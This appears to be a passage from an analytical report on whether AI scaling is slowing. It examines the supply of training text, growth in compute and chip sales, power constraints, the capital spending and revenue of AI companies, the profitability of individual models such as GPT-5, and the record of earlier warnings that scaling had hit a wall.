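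The 2022 forecast was roughly right about demand. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than Epoch AI's first estimate of the whole stock of high-quality text. By then developers had learned to use text that the forecast left out.

The old estimate stayed in circulation after Epoch AI had abandoned it. In April 2024 Stanford University's AI Index repeated the warning that text could run out soon. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, was already saying that there was enough public text for another five or six years, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* The International AI Safety Report for 2026 still puts the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and warns that training datasets are approaching this limit. The two estimates measure different things, so an official could conclude from one that text had nearly run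 out and from the other that plenty remained.

Leading companies do not publish the size of their datasets, but a rule of thumb gives a rough idea of where matters stand in 2026. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a run that makes the best use of its computation has about 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the computation and D the number of tokens, then

C = 6 × (D/20) × D, so D = √(20C/6).

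A run of 10^26 operations would need about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the usable stock. A run would need about 5×10^28 operations to use up the stock, 100 times as many as Grok 4, the largest run on one of Epoch AI's lists. Many developers train smaller models on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B, for example, had ten times as many tokens per parameter as the rule suggests. At that ratio, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the stock. By this estimate, a shortage of text is not yet holding back the largest runs, which is consistent with the faster fall in loss in 2026.

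The rule dates from 2022 and newer designs may need more text, so the calculation can't give an exact date for the start of a shortage. Developers' spending may be a more useful early signal. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories spend far more on computation than on data and expects this to reverse if data become the bottleneck.

### Substitutes for human text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, which they consider too little to prevent a shortage. Bengio and colleagues give higher figures for video, up to 10 quadrillion tokens, but point out that one frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Paying people to write more text would cost far too much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total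 hundreds of billions of dollars.

Models can produce text much more cheaply than people can. According to a 2024 report, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training on this text risks model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output gradually produce text less like the human writing they started from. In 2023 experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, cited by Villalobos and colleagues, repeated training on generated text made the output more uniform and less realistic.

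Sampling alone can cause some of this loss. Suppose a phrase occurs once in every million sentences of human writing, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the phrase never appears, in which case the successor cannot learn it. After several generations, many rare phrases would be gone.

The harm depends on how developers use the generated text. Several groups found that they could reduce it by mixing in human text or making the generated text more varied. Generated data also works well when a program can check it. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, entirely on synthetic data. Bengio and colleagues report that recent reasoning models learned from millions of their own verified chains of reasoning, but see a greater risk of collapse in creative writing and strategic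 planning, where checking is hard or impossible.

The evidence on collapse is therefore a good reason not to replace human text entirely, but it doesn't show that pretraining will soon stop improving. If human text did run short, mathematics and code would probably be affected last, so an official who followed only those fields could miss the effect elsewhere.

Better methods may also reduce the need for text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Nobody knows how much of this improvement comes from learning more from each token. If most of it does, it could roughly offset the 2.4-fold annual growth in dataset size.

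### Growth in computing power

Earlier reports also described a slowdown in computation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported early signs that diminishing returns were "already dampening the drive for ever-larger models". It estimated that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. It estimated that a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar one 90%. It added that the best results already exceeded these figures, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

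CSET had two pieces of evidence that developers were responding to these returns. First, growth in the computation used for the largest models appeared to be slowing. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and slower growth at the start of the 2020s. Second, people downloaded medium-sized open models more than the largest ones.

The slowdown, if it happened, did not last. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the average for the most notable AI models of all kinds at 4.1-fold a year since 2010. CSET may have been right that growth had eased from an exceptional rate, but at fivefold a year computation still grows 125-fold in three years. The download figures were weak evidence because people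 download models that their own computers can run.

Chip sales are now the better early measure, because developers have to buy or rent chips before training on them. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The data contain some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

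The total amount of computing power in the world responds more slowly than sales, because it includes the chips of earlier years. Suppose sales rise sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in every year after that:

| Year | Computing power sold | Total to date | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 7.0 times |
| 3 | 15 | 22 | 3.1 times |
| 4 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7 times |
| 5 | 93.8 | 153.3 | 2.6 times |

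Sales growth drops to its new rate in year 3, but growth in the total stock is still settling towards that rate in year 5. Published figures from Epoch AI look similar. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 entry in *Data Insights* puts the latest annual growth at 2.6-fold. Someone watching only the total could mistake the after-effect of the 2023 surge for a new slowdown.

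Leading companies can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI's computing power has been growing around fourfold a year. If all three companies grew at that pace while the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, their share would rise from 25% to 40% in 2026, 64% in 2027 and 102% in 2028. Their growth must therefore slow within a few years unless chip production accelerates, even if the returns to scaling do not change.

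Bengio and colleagues calculate that the largest training runs would use about 3,000 times as much computation by 2030 if fivefold annual growth continued, but they also report forecasts of 125-fold growth without hard limits on energy, chips or data. Over five years, 125-fold growth is about 2.6-fold a year, close to the current growth in chip sales. A forecaster who expects 125-fold growth should therefore expect annual growth to fall below fivefold.

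### Why computation per run has become a poor guide

Analysts used to judge a model's likely capability from the number of arithmetic operations in its training run, which worked when methods changed slowly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. At a threefold rate, if a model takes 3×10^26 operations to train this year, an equally capable one would take 10^26 next year and about 3×10^25 the year after. GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 but beats it on a range of tests. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks pretraining loss is a much better guide to capability than total operations per run.

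Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train fits this pattern. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, may have exceeded 10^26. Nesov, guessing from outside the company, supposes that Fable 5 took 3×10^26 operations and that methods developed since then make computation three times as productive. If so, a company could now train an equally capable model with 10^26.

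Nesov also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining existing base models and release the later versions as new models. If so, an analyst has to decide whether to count only the added computation or all computation since the first version. A series that switches between the two counts would show a sudden fall or jump unrelated to returns.

The final run is also a small part of what companies spend. Bengio and colleagues report that research and development makes up most of AI companies' spending on computation. If a company doubled its experiments, discovered better methods and used less computation in its next flagship run, an observer who tracked only flagship runs would record a decline in scaling.

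A company's total computation, broken down by use into experiments, training and serving customers, would be a better indicator. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computation as one of three measures that the company now reports and plans to let independent evaluators monitor. Outsiders would need the same figures from Anthropic's competitors to tell a slowdown at one company from a general one.

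### Components and electricity

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and memory, rather than processors, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. An official who counted only processor output would therefore have overestimated how many finished chips could reach data centres.

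New capacity takes years to build. Bengio and colleagues say a chip fabrication plant takes three to five years, and Villalobos and colleagues note that upgrading power transmission often takes many years. Planners can therefore use 2026 construction projects to foresee some limits on supply in 2029, with much longer warning than any benchmark gives.

AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. Total chip sales have grown more slowly, so a growing share of chips is going to the largest sites.

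Bengio and colleagues expect that the United States can supply enough electricity for training runs of about 10 gigawatts, partly by connecting data centres in different regions. They conclude that energy will probably not stop the growth of computation before 2030. However, they estimate that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and the upper part of that range exceeds the supply they expect. Forecasters they cite expect AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

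They are similarly confident about chips. They report that chip production could allow a run with 100,000 times GPT-4's computation by 2030, while existing growth rates require only 10,000 times. But the fivefold annual growth they give elsewhere would require about 78,000 times by 2030, starting from 2023, which uses up most of that margin. Neither estimate leaves much room for a delay in memory or packaging.

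### Telling a supply limit from falling returns

When a company runs short of chips, its computation grows more slowly but each additional unit does as much good as before. When returns fall, computation grows on schedule but each unit does less. Both produce the same disappointing line on a chart of progress against time. Suppose that a tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points to a capability index:

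| Situation | Growth in computation per year | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established trend | 5 times | 10 points | 7.0 points |
| Supply limit | 2.5 times | 10 points | 4.0 points |
| Falling returns | 5 times | 5.7 points | 4.0 points |

The annual gain is the gain per tenfold increase in computation multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which computation grows that year. An analyst who knows only the last column can't distinguish the second row from the third. The analyst can tell them apart by plotting capability against computation, as long as the plot also accounts for better algorithms.

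More chips and power plants would restore growth in the second row but do much less in the third.

A shortage of data is harder to classify, because it can make the returns to computation fall. Lu gives a version of the scaling law with separate terms for the model and its data:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss floor. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If the supply of text stops growing, the last term stops shrinking, and the loss can never fall below E + B·D^(−β), however large the model becomes. Epoch AI estimates that training larger models on a fixed stock of text could still give developers the equivalent of up to a 100-fold increase in computation before progress reached a plateau. On a chart of loss against computation, that plateau would look like a failure of scaling.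 New data would restore progress, so a government would need to know the size and quality of the datasets before concluding that scaling itself had stopped working.

Growth in computation can also slow because companies want less of it, possibly because returns are falling. CSET suspected that this was happening. Chip rental prices would help to distinguish weak demand from short supply, since they should rise when buyers cannot get enough chips and fall when buyers lose interest. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which suggests a shortage. However, much of that demand comes from customers using finished models, and it can remain strong for some time after larger training runs have stopped being worthwhile.

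A company may also slow its scaling on purpose. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reports. Anthropic's loss curve may flatten for a while as a result, even with no shortage of supplies or fall in returns.

Bengio and colleagues list data, chips, energy and capital among the possible bottlenecks. They consider continued exponential growth in the inputs technically feasible until around 2030, and are much less sure about later years. For chips, their judgment holds only if companies keep investing at the current rate. They do not know whether companies will, and call this a major source of uncertainty about AI capabilities in the coming years.

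## Capital spending, revenue and revenue per model

Developers can increase their computation only while somebody pays for it, so governments can also track the industry's finances. Capital spending is what companies spend on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. It reflects buyers' expectations when they placed their orders, often one to two years before the equipment runs. Revenue reflects what customers think of models already on sale. Revenue per model is the income one model earns over its commercial life, compared with the cost of developing it. Nobody can calculate it until a successor has replaced the model.

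Suppose returns to scaling flattened in January 2027. A developer would see the shortfall in its training loss during the run and might release a disappointing model in April. Customers would try it over the summer, and weak sales would appear in third-quarter accounts, published around the end of October. Capital spending might keep rising into 2028 as suppliers delivered orders placed in 2026. All three measures therefore lag the technology, although capital spending leads other things governments plan for, such as demand for power.

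### Spending by the largest cloud companies

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. In 2024 they had spent about $250 billion in the whole year. They have raised their plans for 2026 since January:

| Company | 2026 plan as of January | As of July | As of October |
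|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The guidance for 2027 does not yet include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. That would be a record, but only 35–39% more than in 2026, less than half the growth rate of the latest quarter. An official tracking only total dollars would miss that slowdown.

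The top of the 2026 range fell slightly in October because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion. Microsoft made the cut because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, not because it had lost confidence, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

The plans of the three companies other than Amazon imply that their combined spending will rise by at least 23% in the fourth quarter. Subtracting the roughly $515 billion that all four companies had spent by the end of September from their plans for the year leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. This is another false sign of flattening, because Amazon's plan covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much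 like purchases.

Companies have already committed to much of their spending for the next few years. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, along with $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Meta will start paying rent on a data centre project in Texas in 2028 and on one in Louisiana in 2029. Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If returns flattened next year, companies would still spend much of this money on schedule, so capital spending would probably not reflect the flattening for a year or more.

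About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the 12 months from October 2026, and about $448 billion by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). Roughly $214 billion, almost a quarter of total commitments, comes from arrangements with termination rights or unmet conditions, such as a partner raising its own finance or a regulator giving approval. Companies can drop these arrangements before any chips are delivered, so new orders and cancellations would give an earlier warning than spending.

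The headline total is a poor guide to growth. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost it nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $39 billion. The $70 billion due over the next 12 months is 1.8 times that. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. To stay on that trend, Anthropic would have to buy far more computing than it has committed to, probably on short contracts, and it could quickly stop buying it.

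### Who pays for it

The four cloud companies used to pay for their data centres comfortably out of their own earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026 from $209 billion a year earlier. It was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. In June, Epoch AI had forecast that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in about that quarter (*The finances of AI*).

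Spending that depends on borrowing can fall because lenders have become nervous, even if models are improving as fast as before. 吕 reports that Anthropic warned investors that some of its partners rely on outside finance to build computing capacity, and that tighter credit could delay that capacity, reduce it or make it more expensive. Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But 吕 reports that in early November some investors were considering a valuation of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, down from the $2 trillion expected earlier, and OpenAI had cut the target for its new funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

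Share prices are too noisy to settle whether returns to scaling are flattening. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in one day after reporting that its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors were partly worried about slower growth in its search business. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in the same week.

Total capital spending is also an imprecise measure of scaling. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, so $1 trillion would buy about 26 gigawatts if all of it went to such data centres. But Amazon's total includes warehouses, and Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. Official statistics are worse. The Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, found that the categories economists label as AI-related investment include medical equipment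 and office supplies but exclude data centre construction, according to The Star's *AI clouds up the economic dashboard*. A government that wanted to use capital spending as an indicator would have to collect its own figures.

### The fibre boom of 1996–2001

Beth Hammack, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, has suggested that the AI boom could mirror the internet build-out of the late 1990s. One similarity is that information-processing equipment has recently returned to its early-2000s share of American companies' equipment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

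The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to new competitors, and new and old companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which had been roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic then settled to doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold if it doubles once a year. A company that built for the faster rate would have had roughly 250 times the capacity it needed.

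| Measure | When it turned down |
|---|---|
| Technology share prices | Spring 2000 |
| Capital spending by US telecoms companies | After 2000; roughly halved by 2003 |
| Survival of the most indebted builders | 2001–2002, including Global Crossing and WorldCom |
| Internet traffic | Never; it kept roughly doubling each year |
| Capacity of a single fibre | Never |

Demand kept growing and the technology kept improving while spending collapsed. Engineers had learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, and the capacity of the best commercial systems rose from about 40 gigabits a second per fibre in 1996 to more than a terabit by 2001. This made the glut worse, because companies could multiply the capacity of cables already in the ground by replacing the equipment at their ends.

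Capital spending on optical networks was a poor indicator of technical progress. Its rise up to 2000 reflected a bad forecast of demand, and its fall reflected debt and excess capacity. An official in 2002 who inferred from the fall that optical networking had reached its limits would have been wrong. The same inference would be just as unsafe if AI spending fell in 2028, particularly since any given level of AI performance gets much cheaper every year. Better algorithms let companies do more with equipment they already own, as sending extra colours of light through existing fibre did for network operators.

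The comparison has limits. Most of the fibre laid in the boom sat unused, whereas Microsoft had more customers in October 2026 than it could serve. AI equipment also ages faster than fibre, which can last for decades. Google depreciates its servers and networking equipment, which made up about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter, over six years. Later internet companies could buy the unused fibre cheaply and use it for years. Unused AI chips would lose most of their value much sooner, so their owners would have a stronger reason to rent them out at any price they could get.

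### Chip-rental prices

Chip rental prices respond to demand much faster than capital spending does, because companies can start or stop renting at short notice. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after the first quarter of 2026, reports that the price of computing power had historically fallen by around 30% a year as chips became more efficient, but then rose by 30% in four months, the first sharp increase.

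Suppose a chip rents for $2.00 an hour, about the price Todd gives for Nvidia's H100. At the usual rate of decline, it would rent for $1.78 four months later. If the price rose 30% instead, it would be $2.60, 46% above the trend. The gap from the trend is the useful signal, because a government that took any fall in price as a warning would get one almost every year.

Todd expects the price of computing power to move towards the value of what one more AI worker produces with it. If new models stopped being worth more to their users, rental prices should therefore fall faster than new chips alone can explain. Todd also wondered whether the rise in rental prices was a temporary effect of Anthropic's coding agents. Demand from people using finished models can also keep rental prices high, and a new generation of chips such as Nvidia's Rubin can lower them, regardless of the returns to training.

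The difference between short-term and long-term prices for computing avoids part of this problem. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic paid "significantly more" for computing under short-term commitments than under its multi-year deals that quarter. Buyers pay this premium when chips are scarce and they expect them to be easier to get later. If demand weakened, owners with idle chips would probably cut their short-term prices first, and the premium would shrink or reverse. Regulators could ask cloud companies for both prices, which are written into contracts.

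### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic provided the clearest recent case of slowing revenue in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Growth if that pace lasted a year | 35-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Operating result | $974m profit | $567m loss |
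| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Its quarterly revenue rose by nearly $7 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. But the second quarter's growth rate could not have lasted, and the third quarter's, if sustained for a year, would still multiply revenue almost fivefold.

The operating loss is a weaker signal than the slowdown. It includes about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge for a rise in the value of convertible notes. The fall in the adjusted margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the charitable charges, is more informative. Nolan attributes it largely to expensive short-term computing,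 so it reflects a shortage of chips more than weak demand.

An earlier apparent slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth did not last. Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* estimated that the company's revenue had grown tenfold a year since reaching $1 billion annualised, but only sevenfold a year since July 2025, and suggested that growth might have begun to slow. You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that Anthropic then more than tripled its revenue run rate in the first quarter of 2026. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it reacts faster than quarterly accounts but exaggerates any good or bad month.

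Todd predicted in the spring that Anthropic might grow more slowly once it had caught up with OpenAI, because it would have less of OpenAI's market left to take. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year, so Anthropic's third-quarter pace is close to what Todd described. A company's growth can slow because it has finished overtaking a rival, so combined revenue is a better guide to the industry. OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion in August, and Anthropic's was $68 billion in the third quarter. The total already exceeds the $85 billion that, according to the technology news site The Information, the two companies had optimistically projected for 2027.

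Even combined revenue needs careful interpretation, because it can include money that companies pass on to their partners. Anthropic shares some of its revenue with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. If OpenAI began reporting only what it keeps, its reported revenue would fall by a fifth even if its sales had not changed.

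### Why revenue slows

Weaker models, slow adoption and cheaper competitors can all lead to disappointing total revenue. The cause matters for scaling policy because only weaker models suggest that returns to scaling have fallen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, favours weaker models as the explanation for Anthropic's quarter. Mowshowitz says users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's terms for retaining customer data also put some people off Fable, and business use may dip in summer. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. On this account, Anthropic's models were weak only relative to its rivals', which is not evidence of flattening across the industry. Anthropic's own capability index also kept rising throughout the quarter.

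By Anthropic's own figures, price competition explains only a small part of the fall in quarterly revenue growth from 144% to 47%. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise growth only to about 52%. However, the $600 million does not include revenue lost from customers who left for a cheaper supplier, and some customers may have bought more because prices fell.

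Revenue is a particularly poor measure of competition from open-weight models. A business that moves its work to a downloaded model on its own computers may pay the developer nothing, in which case AI companies lose its spending even though it uses AI as much as before. China's six leading AI companies, which include important suppliers of open-weight models, earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

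Slow adoption is harder to see from inside one company. The Institute of International Finance warned in 2025 that returns would probably plateau if AI use stayed concentrated among a few large cloud companies and specialist firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has found no break in American productivity growth so far, so any effect of AI on the wider economy is still too small to detect. But Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September, so slow adoption is unlikely to be the main cause of its slowdown.

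Revenue is the number of tokens sold multiplied by the average price per token, so an analyst should begin by separating the two. Revenue grows by 47% if usage grows by 47% at constant prices. It also grows by 47% if usage almost triples and prices halve, which would be a very different market. The next step is to compare the company with others:

| Cause | Usage at the company | Usage elsewhere | Price of models of similar quality | Customers moving to its newest model |
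|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its models have fallen behind | Slows | Grows at other frontier companies | Steady | Few |
| No company's new models are much better | Slows | Slows at other frontier companies | Falls as cheaper models catch up | Few, at any company |
| Adoption is slow | Slows | Slows | Steady | Many existing customers, but few new ones |
| Open-weight models are taking the work | Slows | Grows at firms that run open models | Falls | Many for hard tasks, few for easy ones |

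A shortage of chips would also hold back usage everywhere, but prices would rise.

The most useful missing figures are those in the last column of the table and the premium customers will pay for a new model over the one it replaces. If that premium shrank at several companies for two or three generations, it would be good evidence that customers saw little improvement. Companies have these numbers in their billing records, and governments could ask for them in confidence, along with tokens sold and the share of customers who leave each quarter.

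### What one model earns

An AI company can lose more money every year even if every model it builds makes a profit. Dario Amodei explains this by treating each model as a separate business. In Amodei's example, which Dubach summarises, a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million, while the company is already training a successor that costs ten times as much. If the pattern repeats, and we ignore the cost of running the models, the accounts look like this:

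| Year | Income from the latest finished model | Cost of training the next one | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $0.1bn | −$0.1bn |
| 2 | $0.2bn | $1bn | −$0.8bn |
| 3 | $2bn | $10bn | −$8bn |
| 4, if costs rise tenfold again | $20bn | $100bn | −$80bn |
| 4, if the next model costs the same as the last | $20bn | $10bn | +$10bn |

Every model earns twice what it cost, but the company reports a profit only when it stops scaling up. Amodei describes one way the industry could settle down, in which scaling reaches a limit, training costs level off, and companies collect the profits from their last generation of models. A sudden improvement in an AI company's profits could therefore be an early sign of flattening, at least until competitors caught up and forced prices down.

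*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) examines whether GPT-5 earned back its costs while it was OpenAI's flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI does not report income by model, so the estimate counts everything the company sold in those four months. Revenue was about $6 billion, and the computing needed to answer users, including non-paying users, cost about $4 billion. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, or roughly 30% of revenue (90% interval 25% to 45%).

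Other running costs used up most of the gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues estimate $1 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing and $0.2 billion for legal and office costs, so OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for any research. It also owed Microsoft around 20% of its revenue, which probably pushed it into a loss.

Against this income we have to set the cost of developing GPT-5, and there is no clean way to decide what that was. Nobody can say exactly how much of the research behind earlier reasoning models, or of the experiments that failed, belongs to GPT-5. The choice changes the answer completely:

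| What counts as GPT-5's development cost | Amount | Gross profit minus that cost | Time needed to earn it back at GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for one typical frontier training run | $0.5bn | +$1.5bn | 1 month |
| All OpenAI's research in the four months before launch | $5bn | −$3bn | 10 months |
| All OpenAI's research in 2025 | $15bn | −$13bn | 30 months |

The $0.5 billion is a general estimate by Bengio and colleagues for a frontier training run. It makes GPT-5 look very profitable, but it leaves out salaries and experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's spending on computing for research grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The $15 billion is too high a cost to set against four months of sales,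 because it covers a whole year of research, some of it for later models.

The middle row is the fairest of the three, though Sevilla and colleagues call even its assumption conservative. On that assumption, GPT-5 earned back about 40% of its development cost. OpenAI's gross profit for all of 2025, about $4.3 billion, was 29% of its research spending that year, so the conclusion does not depend on the four-month window. The company-wide accounts look worse, with a reported operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

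A model that loses money can still be a good investment. Sevilla and colleagues point out that GPT-5's research also feeds into its successors, and that a model which demonstrates progress attracts customers and investors. They compare OpenAI with Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. The trend in the ratio of gross profit to cost is therefore a better indicator of flattening than whether one model makes a profit. Suppose GPT-5's successor cost $15 billion by the same rule and earned a gross profit of $6 billion. The loss would have tripled, from $3 billion to $9 billion, but the ratio would still be 40%. If the gross profit were only $3 billion, the ratio would have halved to 20%.

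The ratio depends on how long a model stays on sale. GPT-5's time on sale was short because competitors were improving quickly, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken its base model within three months. If progress stalled, models would stay on sale longer and could earn back more of their costs. GPT-5 made a gross profit of about $0.5 billion a month, so at that rate it would have covered its $5 billion cost in ten months. An official who saw the ratio rise from 40% to 100% might conclude that scaling had become profitable, when the ratio had risen only because no one had built a better model.

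## How reliable the signals have been

Every year since 2022, someone prominent has announced that AI scaling was reaching its limits. A fair way to score these warnings is to count one as correct if the loss, capability or income it concerned fell below its established trend within 12 months. This rule counts warnings that were merely early as wrong, and some verdicts may change. The computer scientist Narayanan points out that productivity gains are obvious at once, while true progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

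### Gary Marcus and the wall of 2022

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He repeated its two main arguments in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025). The first was that developers had shown that larger models predicted words better, which is not the same as understanding them. The second was that the scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, arguably had.

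Neither argument was based on a measurement that had got worse. In the year that followed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the loss of its models fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. The alarm was wrong about timing but sound as a caution, since nothing guarantees that the power law holds outside the range where researchers have tested it. But Marcus gave no date and named no measure, and said in 2024, "I didn't know exactly when it would happen." If real flattening has a 10% chance of beginning in any given year, someone who predicts it every year, with no information about when it will begin, has a 65% chance of being right at least once in a decade.

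Marcus renewed the claim in February 2025 with more specific evidence. Elon Musk's company xAI had trained Grok 3 with 15 times the computation of Grok 2, and the new model still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. Those mistakes show low reliability, which is different from a fall in returns. If loss follows the exponent of 0.05 that OpenAI measured in 2020, with no floor, 15 times the computation reduces it by about 13%. The scaling law therefore roughly predicts a somewhat better model that still makes silly mistakes.

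Events over the following year also went mostly against this second alarm. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models improved rapidly during 2025 in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics. Marcus also expected a major financial correction, "possibly soon", but by early February 2026 the four largest cloud companies were planning to spend more than $640 billion in a year. He was closer to right in doubting that reasoning models would do as well in the open-ended real world as in mathematics and code, where developers can generate plenty of verified data. METR's November 2026 tests found much the same unevenness.

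### The reports of November 2024

Over a few days in November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported trouble with the next models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Information covered Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, and the Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's newsletter on the AI industry, quotes the story's main findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than the last flagship. When training finished, employees found that it improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better at language but perhaps not at coding. They blamed a shortage of good data for the smaller gain. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had been a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off.

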